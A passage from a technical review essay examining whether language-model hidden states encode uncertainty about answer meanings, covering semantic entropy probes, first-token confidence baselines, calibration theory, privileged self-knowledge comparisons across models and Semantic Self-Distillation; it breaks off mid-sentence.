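The study measured agreement by sampling ten more answers at a temperature of 0.7 and counting the share that meant the same as the original answer. It then compared how well agreement and first-token confidence predicted whether the original answer was correct. First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for agreement. It was ahead for all six combinations of model and dataset, but the lead was statistically significant in only three. Combining the two measures raised the AUROC by just 0.021 on average.

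Meaning does add something, but first-token confidence has the advantage of using the model's exact probabilities, while agreement is estimated from ten random answers. For a more equal comparison, Gabriel and Wang also measured the share of the ten sampled answers that start with the same word as the original answer, which gave an AUROC of 0.752. Comparing whole meanings across the same ten samples scored about 0.04 higher.

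Gabriel and Wang predicted correctness and did not test a probe, so their study can't tell us what semantic entropy probes read. More relevant is the correlation they report between first-token confidence and agreement in meaning, which averaged 0.67 and ranged from 0.54 to 0.76. If both measures followed a bell curve and half of the questions counted as high-agreement, a correlation of r would correspond to an AUROC of

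1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(r / √2)

For r = 0.67, this gives an AUROC of about 0.81. The conversion is rough, because agreement scores don't follow a bell curve and agreement with one answer is not quite the same as semantic entropy. But 0.81 is well within the range of 0.7 to 0.95 that Kossen and colleagues report for their probes. So a good AUROC for a semantic entropy probe doesn't by itself show that the hidden state contains more than first-token entropy.

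Researchers can test this by training a classifier on first-token entropy, with the same labels, and comparing it with the probe on the same questions. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Confidence Without Cause*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct physics problems with an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in which an object is moving. A pre-answer probe predicted whether changes to this detail would substantially lower the model's confidence in the right answer. Its AUROC was 0.760, well above the 0.651 of a classifier that saw only the words of the problem. But a classifier trained on next-token entropy reached 0.727, and the probe's lead over it was too small to rule out chance.

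Kossen and colleagues compared their probes with several other methods but not with first-token entropy. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made that comparison on PopQA, but their probe predicts whether the model can reach a right answer rather than semantic entropy.

### Signs of information about later tokens

If a probe reads only first-token entropy, it should fail when the first token has nothing to do with the answer's content. Full-sentence answers can test this because they often begin with a word like "The". Yeom and colleagues collected 500 such answers from Qwen3.5-9B, aligned them at the token where the answer itself begins, and measured how much probability the model gave to tokens that begin the right answer. This probability predicted correctness well at that token, but no better than chance two or more tokens earlier.

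Yet the probes of Kossen and colleagues could also predict semantic entropy before sentence-length answers, and they often did best in the middle layers, which are less tied to predicting the next token. This is evidence against the simplest form of the deflationary explanation, but it isn't decisive, because early tokens can reflect doubt without naming an answer. When a model's answer is uncertain, the way it starts the sentence may be too. Yeom and colleagues found higher entropy in wrong answers than in right ones at every position they plotted in their collected sentences, including positions before the token that decided the answer.

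Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for later uncertainty in the hidden states directly. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on web text and on its own chat answers and recorded the states at each position. They then sorted the states by the entropy of the next token, and again by the entropy of the token after that, and averaged the states in each group. In both cases, the averages lay in order along a curve, with low entropies at one end and high ones at the other. They also found a curve for a running average of entropy over the tokens still to come. (Pushing the hidden states along the curve for next-token entropy barely changed the model's output, so that curve may reflect the entropy without helping to set it.)

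These results suggest that a hidden state carries some information about how uncertain the model will be several tokens later, but they don't show how much. Averaging many states can reveal a pattern too faint to use on a single question, and the study does not report how well one state predicts later entropy. Neighbouring tokens may also tend to have similar entropies, in which case sorting by one token's entropy would partly sort by the other's. The study measures entropy over tokens rather than meanings, so a choice between "film" and "movie" counts as much as one between Fincher and Tarantino.

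There is better evidence that hidden states contain information about upcoming words. English speakers choose between "a" and "an" according to the next word, so a model needs some information about that word to predict the article well. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), researchers trained a linear map to predict the next position's hidden state from the state where the model picks the article. They then read the following word off the predicted state. In late layers, the actual word was among the top five candidates about 90 per cent of the time. Results were much worse for randomly chosen tokens, which need less planning. The test used only cases where the model's most probable article and next word both matched the text. It shows that a state can contain a likely future word, but not that it contains the probabilities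 of several.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also studied the topics of whole answers by giving Llama-3.1-70B eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampling 50 answers to each. The instruction-tuned model's answers were concentrated on a few topics, while those of the base model (the version with only the original training on text) were spread over many more. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as a sign that the tuned model settles on a topic before its first token. But a model could favor a few topics without settling on one before it starts to answer, so concentrated answers alone don't establish when it settles.

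A follow-up experiment found some relevant information in the model's stored states for the prompt. The researchers had the model answer the question about food and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Before the report, they replaced the prompt's states with states from a prompt about haggis. This could make the model wrongly report that the opening was not its own. So the model compares its answer with information stored in the prompt's states. But the second prompt contained the word "haggis", so its states were bound to carry the topic. The experiment doesn't show that the states for "Think of a food" already contain the food the model will choose, let alone the probabilities of several foods.

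### Why training might favour such a state

Nakkiran and colleagues offer a more substantial explanation of why a model might have information about the meanings of its future answers. Their explanation starts from calibration. A model's semantic confidence is the share of its sampled answers that have the most common meaning. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often that meaning is right. For example, among questions on which its confidence is 70 per cent, the most common meaning should be right 70 per cent of the time.

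In pretraining, a model reads a vast amount of text and adjusts its weights to lower its loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident on a certain set of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them. The part of its loss that depends on this confidence is

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696 nats per question

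If the model lowered its confidence to 60 per cent, its loss would fall to 0.673. A miscalibrated model can therefore always reduce its loss by adjusting its confidence, without learning any new facts.

To make the saving, the model must lower the probability of every string that expresses its favourite answer. But it produces text one token at a time, so it has to start with the first token, and the right adjustment depends on where each token is likely to lead. Suppose the model's favourite answer to the Fight Club question is David Fincher, with a total probability of 0.7. It can begin with "David", with "It" (as in "It was David Fincher") or with "Quentin". Lowering the total to 0.6 changes the first-token probabilities as follows:

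| First token | Old probability | Chance that the answer will be Fincher | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "David" | 0.50 | 1 | 0.43 |
| "It" | 0.30 | 2/3 | 0.30 |
| "Quentin" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.27 |

The calculation requires the numbers in the third column. It also requires the overall confidence of 0.7, because the correction applies only to questions on which the model is 70 per cent confident. If nothing in the model tracks these quantities, the model can't make the correction and the extra 0.02 nats will remain. In this sense, pretraining would reward a model for representing its distribution over meanings before it starts to answer.

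Nakkiran and colleagues prove only part of this argument, namely that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no correction of this type would lower its loss. The result holds for any model, any set of questions and any way of grouping answers. They also prove an approximate version.

They assume that pretraining removes any error the model could easily learn to correct. This is plausible, since developers watch the loss closely and train to reduce it. A theorem by Błasiok and colleagues supports a similar claim about neural networks in general, but nobody has proved this assumption for language models.

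The link between knowing the distribution and being able to correct it is partly proved. If a model has access to its confidence at every point in the answer, as in the third column, a small extra circuit can compute the corrected token probabilities. The model could therefore represent the correction compactly, but the proof doesn't show whether training would find it.

Together, these steps imply that a base model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution over meanings from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues call this claim heuristic. It also runs only from self-prediction to calibration, so finding that a model is calibrated fits the theory but does not prove that the model can predict its own answers. It might have become calibrated in some other way.

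Their experiments fit the theory. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers per question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or a full sentence, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Calibration was often poor after training that rewards preferred answers, to which the theory doesn't apply. Mistral-7B, for example, stayed fairly well calibrated after fine-tuning on sample conversations, which uses the same loss as pretraining, but its calibration became much worse after further training on which of two answers people preferred.

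A result from Yeom and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the theory. They trained pre-answer probes to predict whether a model would get multiple-choice questions right. The AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.87 for instruction-tuned models, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for the Llama base models. If base models are the ones whose hidden states encode their answers in advance, one might expect the opposite. The two findings don't contradict each other, because these probes predicted correctness, and a hidden state can encode the distribution over answers perfectly without indicating whether the model will be right. But the deflationary explanation accounts for the difference more directly, since Yeom and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models tend to give their answer in the first token, whereas base models often begin with filler.

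### Can a model learn to predict its own answers?

One way to test the theory is to train models to predict their own distributions over meanings, which needs no answer key, and check whether the models that learn this easily are also calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues ran this test on five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

The researchers sampled 50 solutions to each problem and kept only the final answers. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed, to produce these answers immediately and in the same proportions as the original model. The adapter had rank 8, meaning it changes each weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices, one with eight columns and the other with eight rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this adds about 65,000 numbers to the existing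 17 million.

To score the adapter on new problems, they used

gap = average log loss of the adapter − semantic entropy of the original model

Semantic entropy appears here because it is the lowest loss that any predictor of the model's answers can achieve. If the answers split 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the entropy is 0.90 nats, so a perfect adapter would have a loss of 0.90 and a gap of zero. An adapter that gave each answer a probability of one third would have a loss of 1.10 and a gap of 0.20.

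They did this for short answers, full sentences and chain-of-thought answers, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer. With five models, that gave 15 results. As the theory predicts, calibration was good where the gap was small. The gap was large and calibration was poor for the chain-of-thought answers and the smallest model's full sentences. The pattern therefore rests mostly on the contrast between answers with and without written reasoning, which could differ in calibration for other reasons. The evidence is also limited because all 15 results come from one family of models and one dataset.

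The experiment has a more basic limitation as evidence for semantic entropy probes. Unlike a linear probe, the adapter changes the computation in every layer, and its training used 50 sampled answers to each of thousands of problems. Its success shows that the model can predict its own answers after a small modification. The unmodified hidden state might still lack that prediction, or hold it in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

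The adapter's task is also harder in that it has to predict the probability of each answer, while the probe only has to classify the entropy as high or low. A probe could succeed even if the state contained nothing as detailed as a distribution over meanings.

### When the model reasons first

Chain-of-thought helps because writing out steps lets a model reach answers it could not have produced at once. For the same reason, the model often can't predict its final answer before it starts reasoning. An adapter that predicts the answer immediately would have to skip the reasoning, and if it could do so reliably, the reasoning would have been mostly unnecessary. When it can't, the theory's condition fails, and we should no longer expect calibration.

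Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on maths problems when they answered directly, but poorly calibrated when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of the samples was often much lower than its accuracy would warrant. Semantic entropy was therefore higher than the models' risk of error would suggest.

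*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) traces how answers develop during written arithmetic. Linear probes could read the carries (the digits passed from one column to the next) from the hidden states. But when the researchers interrupted the reasoning at different stages and asked for the answer, it changed substantially and usually became stably correct only near the end. The researchers warn against treating an answer that a probe can decode early as final.

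A probe that reads the hidden state before a long chain of reasoning may still predict whether the final answers will vary. A signal in that state that the problem is hard may be enough, even without information about the answers themselves.

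## Does the probe read the model's own state or the question's difficulty?

After a language model reads a question, its hidden state contains information about the question, such as its topic, its form and the names in it. The hidden state may also contain information about the model's processing, such as whether it retrieved anything about a person named in the question. A semantic entropy probe could use either kind of information. If it uses only the first, a classifier given only the question's text should do about as well.

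Information in a model's hidden states is privileged if nobody could recover it from the question or from another model's states. Researchers test for it by checking whether a probe on the model's own states outperforms predictors trained without access to the model. In nearly all of these studies, the probes and other predictors predict whether an answer will be right rather than semantic entropy, so the results apply only indirectly to semantic entropy probes.

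Difficulty and the model's state also partly overlap. A question is hard for a model because of what the model has failed to learn, and two models trained on much the same text will share many gaps. If a second model's states predict the first model's errors as well as the first model's own states do, both probes may be detecting features of the question, or each may be detecting a failure of recall in its own model.

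### What the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly. Its input was a vector of the question's text from Sentence-BERT, with nothing from Llama itself. Sentence-BERT has only 22.7 million parameters, and a model this small can represent a question's topic and form but stores few facts. The classifier's AUROC was 0.83 on ParaRel, a set of simple factual queries, and between 0.67 and 0.70 on five other datasets. Much of the score of a correctness probe that reaches 0.8 on such data may therefore come from the text of the questions.

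Llama got nearly everything right in some ParaRel subject areas and nearly everything wrong in others, so the subject alone was a good cue to whether its answer would be right. Having only two options is another cue, because guessing gets half of those questions right. Yes/no questions may have helped the semantic entropy probe on BioASQ in a similar way. Incomplete answer keys can also make right answers count as errors, as when the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field and the model answers "mathematics". Incomplete keys do not affect semantic entropy, but questions with several right answers can still raise it, like the earlier one about composite numbers.

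To estimate how much the model's own state contributes, Seo and colleagues subtract one AUROC from another:

model's contribution ≈ AUROC from hidden states − AUROC from the question's text

On ParaRel the difference is 0.888 − 0.826, or about 0.06. On subject areas absent from the training data, the two scores fell to 0.703 and 0.576, and the difference rose to about 0.13. The hidden states therefore seem to contain something beyond the topic, and this is clearer when the topic doesn't help with the prediction.

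The subtraction is only a rough estimate because AUROCs aren't additive. It attributes to the text everything that the text and the hidden state have in common, including any real sign of failed recall that coincides with a rare name. It can also attribute too little to the text, because Sentence-BERT may miss cues that a larger model would detect in the same question.

Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged its highest probabilities for the first token. On the unfamiliar ParaRel subjects, this average had an AUROC of 0.731, against 0.703 for a neural network that read the whole hidden state. Some of what the model's state adds may therefore be just its confidence in the first token.

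The popularity of a name is an even simpler predictor. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They split the wrong answers into two groups by how much each answer depended on the name. They measured this by blocking the flow of information from the name to later positions and recording how much the model's output probabilities changed. An error counted as driven by an association if the probabilities changed more than the average for right answers. One example is "Chicago", a city closely linked to Obama but not his birthplace.

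For Llama, these were the AUROCs for telling each type of error from right answers:

| Predictor | Errors driven by an association | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person or thing named | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. This is a problem for correctness probes but much less of one for semantic entropy probes. When the model had a strong association, right or wrong, its next-token probabilities were concentrated on a few options, and they were spread out otherwise. Semantic entropy should therefore be low for confident wrong answers too.

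Page views, which anyone can look up, separate the other errors from right answers almost as well as the probe does. The probe's lead of 0.06 may partly result from how the errors were sorted. The other errors are defined as those in which the name had less effect inside the model than it does for the average right answer, so the two groups were bound to differ internally.

### Predicting one model from another

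Another language model is a stronger baseline than page views or a small text classifier, because it can also detect which subjects are obscure and which problems are long. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used a second model in this way to test whether models can learn about themselves by introspection. The researchers fine-tuned two models on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, then had both predict what the first would do on new prompts, such as whether it would give an odd or even number. If the first model predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it must be using information that the examples did not supply.

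Llama-3-70B predicted its own responses 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them. The method worked only on simple tasks and failed on those that required reasoning about long outputs, such as stories. But the models predicted what a model would say rather than whether it would be right, which makes the study closer to semantic entropy than the work on correctness is.

For correctness, the advantage largely disappears. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to predict, from an exam question alone, whether each of the two models would answer it correctly. These are the AUROCs:

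| Predictor | Predicting Qwen | Predicting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

If models had useful privileged information, each should be the better predictor of itself. Qwen was slightly better at predicting both. (The accuracies that Xiao and colleagues highlight for predicting Llama, 77.6 and 78.2 per cent, are less informative. Llama gets about 78 per cent of these exam questions right, so a predictor that always said "right" would do as well.)

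They also trained a single 8-billion-parameter model on the records of eight models. Given only the question, it was about 2 percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on one model's record. Other models' records help because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for another kind of self-prediction. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Neither model predicted changes in its own behaviour better than the other model predicted them.

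These studies fine-tuned the predictors, which changes their hidden states, and then used the predictors' written output or token probabilities. The studies could therefore miss privileged information that a linear probe would find in the original model.

### Questions on which two models differ

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide privileged information. Suppose each model's states revealed perfectly whether that model would be right, and nothing else. If models A and B were both right or both wrong on 80 per cent of questions, a probe on B's states would predict A's correctness with 80 per cent accuracy, even though those states contained information only about B.

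Their study used linear probes on unmodified models. They gave factual questions (from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and maths problems (from MATH and GSM1K) to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and recorded whether each answer was right. They saved the hidden state at the question's last token from every fifth layer. For each model, they trained probes to predict its correctness from its own states, from each of the other two models' states and from the output of an embedding model with about 8 billion parameters. An embedding model turns text into vectors.

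On the full test sets, a model's own states had no general advantage in predicting its correctness. On maths problems, the other models' states and the embedding model did as well. On factual questions, a model's own states did slightly better than the embedding model, but only Gemma's also did better than the other language models' states. Gemma's states also tended to be the best at predicting the other models' correctness, so they may just represent questions better.

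The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of maths problems. Ashuach and colleagues therefore took the probes they had trained on all questions and tested them on the remaining ones, where only one model was right. Retraining the probes on this subset would have spoiled the comparison. B is right there exactly when A is wrong, so a probe on B's states could have learned to predict whether B was right and reversed that prediction to get the answer for A.

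In this subset, a model's own states did better for all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, and each lead was statistically significant. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5 per cent. This appears to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own states cover:

share = (own AUROC − best other AUROC) / (1 − best other AUROC)

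Raising an AUROC from 0.50 to 0.53, for example, covers 6 per cent of the distance. In a further analysis, they added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, both as a model to predict and as a rival source of states. The leads in AUROC, averaged over layers, were as follows:

| Model predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
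| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

Probes trained on a model's own states have a significant advantage over those trained on other models' states for every model on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only for Llama on Mintaka. They have no advantage on MATH, and on GSM1K the probes trained on other models' states often did better. Small neural networks gave much the same results as linear probes.

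These leads are small, and both sets of probes predict poorly. The percentages reported with the leads imply that the best rival probes had AUROCs of roughly 0.48 to 0.56 on factual questions in this subset, while probes on the three main models' own states had 0.50 to 0.57. Some drop in AUROC is natural here, since models tend to differ on borderline questions. Even so, the privileged part of the signal is far too weak to account for AUROCs of 0.7 or more on a full test set.

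Choosing questions on which the models differ also puts the rival probe at a disadvantage. Suppose B recalls an answer that A does not. B's state may show signs of successful recall, which the probe has learned from the full training set usually mean that A will be right too. Throughout this subset, those signs are misleading. Some of the gap may therefore arise because B's state misleads the probe, not because A's state helps. The gap would still suggest that hidden states contain information specific to their own model, but its size doesn't measure how much A's state reveals about A.

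The same point weakens one of the study's defences. Ashuach and colleagues consider whether the gap arises because the subset's questions are harder or otherwise unusual. They argue that this should hurt all probes equally, whereas the rival probes got much worse. But the way they chose the questions would hurt the rival probes more anyway.

Their interpretation explains the pattern across layers better than a general quirk of the subset does. On factual questions, the gap was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, and kept growing with depth. According to Cheang and colleagues, a model retrieves what it has stored about a name at roughly layers 10 to 15. On MATH, the gap stayed near zero at every depth, and on GSM1K it was mostly negative.

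Ashuach and colleagues think the difference between facts and maths arises because each model remembers different facts, while the structure of a maths problem makes it hard for every model. Answer length could also explain the difference. The models had at most 32 tokens for a factual answer but up to 2,048 for a maths solution. Whether a long solution succeeds may depend on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe reads its state, which would leave little privileged information to find.

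In another control, the researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns ("This text discusses…") and trained probes on the model's states for that text. These probes kept 75 per cent of the original probes' advantage over guessing on TriviaQA and 54 per cent on Mintaka, but did no better than chance on GSM1K. So the signal in factual questions comes largely from which people and things they mention. It may still depend on the model, because the probes read the model's own states, which could reflect how familiar the names were to that model.

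The study's stated limits are that it shows correlations rather than causes, covers only facts and maths, and mostly uses models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its main result is in the same direction as the small difference Kadavath and colleagues found between two models' P(IK) on questions that only one model answered correctly.

### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) makes this comparison with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model answered logic puzzles that give facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A linear probe used the average hidden state over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin excluded answers that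 stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens.

The probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. But prompt length and the number of proof steps reached 0.686 on their own. Kirin therefore repeated the test on 1,164 new puzzles and gave the baseline six facts about each puzzle as well as the token probabilities. The baseline now reached 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline (95 per cent interval −0.006 to 0.109). The hidden states therefore added little, and possibly nothing, to what difficulty already predicted across different questions.

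The probes did better at comparing answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher than the wrong one in 74 per cent of 73 pairs, compared with 52 per cent for the baseline. But a simple classifier that read the words of the same 48 tokens reached 75 per cent, so the information was also in the text. Over a larger set of pairs, the probe was right 76 per cent of the time when the wrong answer arrived first and only 52 per cent otherwise. The probe may have been detecting that the model was reaching an answer quickly. Tests on school maths and on a related model gave 53 and 57 per cent, neither clearly better than chance.

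Answers to the same question can't be compared this way at the pre-answer position, because they all start from the same hidden state. Kirin's within-question result is therefore evidence about states during reasoning, after the answers have begun to differ by chance. Kirin's test of the state at the last token of the prompt is more relevant to pre-answer probes. Adding that state to the baseline with the six facts raised the AUROC only from 0.681 to 0.709, and Kirin concludes that in these puzzles the prompt alone predicts little beyond difficulty.

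### Making a model unsure of easy questions

Researchers can also keep the questions easy and damage the model. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) did this in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* because strong models get most of the available questions right, which leaves few errors for a probe to learn from. The method could also help separate the model's own state from the question's difficulty, since it can make a model fail on easy questions.

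Researchers used 1,000 easy questions, half about science and half about common sense, and damaged three models in two ways, dropout and unlearning. Dropout adds noise by randomly switching off some values in a model's attention layers. Unlearning trains the model to give its correct answers a lower probability. The researchers trained linear probes to predict correctness from the damaged models' states, then applied the probes to the original models on hard science questions. If dropout or unlearning produced the same internal signs as a real lack of knowledge, the probes should pick out the hard questions that the original models would get wrong.

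Before the model answered, the probes mostly failed to do this. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, close to the 0.47 to 0.64 for probes trained on the undamaged models. The Brier score did improve. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, a set of very hard questions, dropout cut it from 0.719 to 0.267.

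Llama got only a quarter of these questions right, so a probe trained almost entirely on right answers was sure to be far too confident, and anything that lowered its predictions would have helped. A probe that always predicted 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, and none of the pre-answer probes that improved on the original score got below that. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that the gains come mainly from calibration and that the method is unlikely to make probes much better at ranking questions.

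Unlearning could also have given the probes a shortcut. Hager and colleagues applied it to the science questions but not to the common-sense ones, so a probe could learn to give low scores to anything about science. All the hard test questions were about science, so this shortcut alone would lower the predictions without helping to rank the questions. Dropout affected both sets of questions, so it does not have this problem. Hager and colleagues also report that other ways of making a model less accurate, such as giving it ambiguous questions, did not work as well. How the model is made less accurate therefore seems to matter, but the pre-answer results are weak evidence that the probes found a general sign of uncertainty.

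### How to test this for semantic entropy

No one appears to have published a test of whether a model's own states predict its semantic entropy better than another model's states do. Kossen and colleagues kept the question's wording fixed in their passage experiment, but another model given the same prompt could also detect that the passage contained the answer.

Researchers could test this directly with two models of similar ability, A and B. They would measure both models' semantic entropy on several thousand questions, with the same sampling settings and the same method for judging whether two answers mean the same thing. They would train three probes to predict A's entropy, one from A's hidden states, one from B's and one from a text embedding of the question. They would then compare the probes on questions for which one model's entropy is high and the other's is low. If the probes only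 detect features of the question, the probe trained on B's states should do about as well as the one trained on A's.

Ten answers per question would be too few. Samples that small often miss a model's less common answers, so on some questions the two models' entropies would seem to differ only by chance. Sampling fifty answers and requiring a wide gap between the entropies would avoid most of these cases.

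The test would also need to avoid the disadvantage that B's probe had in the study of correctness. Researchers could, for example, use all the questions and first predict A's entropy from the question's text, B's states and B's measured entropy. They could then add A's states and measure how much the prediction improves.

A's states might well have a larger advantage over B's here than they do for correctness, because A's states determine A's first-token entropy and B's do not. If A's states predicted clearly better, that would show that the probe reads something about A, but this could be first-token entropy rather than uncertainty about meaning. To tell these apart, the starting predictor would also have to include A's first-token entropy.

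## Can the hidden state give a probability for each answer?

If a model names Paris as the capital of France 90 per cent of the time and Lyon 10 per cent, its semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. The entropy would be the same if the two shares were reversed, so even a probe that predicted it perfectly could not tell the two cases apart.

Entropy doesn't determine the probability of the most likely answer either. The entropy is 0.69 when two answers have a probability of 50 per cent each, and also when one answer has 81 per cent and three others share the rest equally. So if a hidden state held only the entropy, it would not be possible to read a probability for the answer "Paris" from it.

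The model's distribution over meanings (such as 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for Lyon) would at least have the right form, since it assigns a probability to each answer. Sampling can estimate this distribution, but it is less clear whether it can also be read from the hidden state before the model answers. Nakkiran and colleagues trained an adapter that could reproduce such distributions, but it changed the model's own computation. Several studies from 2026 leave the model unchanged and train a separate network to predict more than an entropy.

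### Semantic Self-Distillation

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to turn the pre-answer state into a distribution over possible answers. They represented each answer by its embedding, a vector produced by an embedding model. Answers with similar meanings usually have similar vectors. For most tests, they compressed each vector to 16 numbers.

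The network reads the hidden state of the last prompt token at one layer. Its output is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of up to ten bell-shaped clouds in the space of embeddings:

q(z | h) = Σₖ πₖ(h) N(z; μₖ(h), σₖ²(h))

Here h is the hidden state, z is an embedding, and πₖ, μₖ and σₖ are the weight, centre and widths of cloud k. For the model that favours Paris, the ideal output would be a cloud of weight 0.9 around the embedding of "Paris" and one of weight 0.1 around that of "Lyon".

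For training, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 questions at a temperature of 1. The questions came from TriviaQA or from MMLU, a set of exam questions, of which they kept those that make sense without their multiple-choice options. Training adjusts the network to maximise

Σ over questions (1/32) Σₛ ln q(zₛ | h)

where zₛ is the embedding of the s-th sampled answer. The network therefore does well when it puts a high density where the model's answers fall. This requires no answer key, and nobody has to group the answers by meaning.

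To measure how spread out the predicted distribution is, Phillips and colleagues use the order-2 Rényi entropy, which has an exact formula for Gaussian mixtures:

H₂ = −ln ∫ q(z | h)² dz

The integral becomes the sum of the squared probabilities when a list of separate answers replaces the density. This sum is the chance that two samples agree. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that chance is 0.82 and H₂ is 0.20. The score for a particular answer is ln q(z′ | h), where z′ is the answer's embedding.

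They first tested whether H₂ predicts wrong answers. These are the AUROCs, averaged over seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Full semantic entropy | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Correctness probe | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Spread of 32 sampled embeddings | 0.699 | 0.647 |

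On TriviaQA, predicting a whole distribution worked less well than predicting a high or low label. With embeddings compressed to 16 numbers, the new method did slightly better than the spread of the sampled embeddings, which it learns to imitate. But the compression lowered the spread's score. With 128 numbers per embedding, the spread scored 0.757 and the new method 0.703.

The scores also depend little on whether the network can represent several distinct answers. The network's best result on TriviaQA, 0.748 for Ministral-8B, came from a version with a single cloud, which can't represent Paris and Lyon as separate possibilities. Increasing the number of clouds from one to ten raised the average AUROC across all models and settings from 0.648 to 0.666.

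### Scoring particular answers

The density of a particular answer is closer to what a credence requires. Phillips and colleagues tested this density by giving the network a question and either the model's own answer or an answer to some other question. The density separated the two with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.99. But this task is fairly easy. For a question about who directed a film, the network can assign a low density to a river or a year because neither is a person's name, without any information about which director the model would name.

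Separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones was much harder. The AUROC was 0.56 to 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.52 to 0.58 on MMLU.

In another test, the network scored the four options of each MMLU question, having trained only on free answers. The option with the highest density was the right one for 29 to 36 per cent of questions, depending on the model, where guessing would get 25 per cent. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figure was 34.6 per cent. Phillips and colleagues point out that this approaches the 35.8 per cent that Llama gets right when it answers freely. I​t is a generous comparison, because picking from four options allows lucky guesses. If the density had picked out the right option whenever Llama could answer freely, and had guessed otherwise, it would have scored

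0.358 + 0.642 × 0.25 = 0.52

Some of the small lead over guessing might also come from the wording of the options, since right options can look different from wrong ones.

A better test than correctness would compare the score of each answer with how often the model gives it. If a model nearly always answers that Lyon is the capital of France, an accurate forecast should give Lyon a high probability, even though the answer is wrong. This test would show directly whether the network can distinguish a model that answers Paris 90 per cent of the time from one that answers Lyon 90 per cent of the time.

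The closest test that Phillips and colleagues report is of the distribution's centre. For Ministral-8B, the centre of the predicted mixture was closer to the average of the 32 sampled embeddings than the model's low-temperature answer was (a mean squared distance of 0.008 against 0.015). But when a model's answers vary, any single answer is bound to differ from their average. We also can't tell from a point between the embeddings of "Paris" and "Lyon" how often the model gives each answer.

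### Why a density is not a probability

Even a perfect forecast of the embeddings would not give the probability of a proposition. A density only yields a probability when one adds it up over a region, and the height at one point can mislead. Suppose embeddings had a single dimension. Answers meaning Paris have a total probability of 0.6 but vary in wording, so their cloud has a width of 0.2. Answers meaning Lyon have a probability of 0.4 and nearly identical wording, with a width of 0.05. The peak densities are

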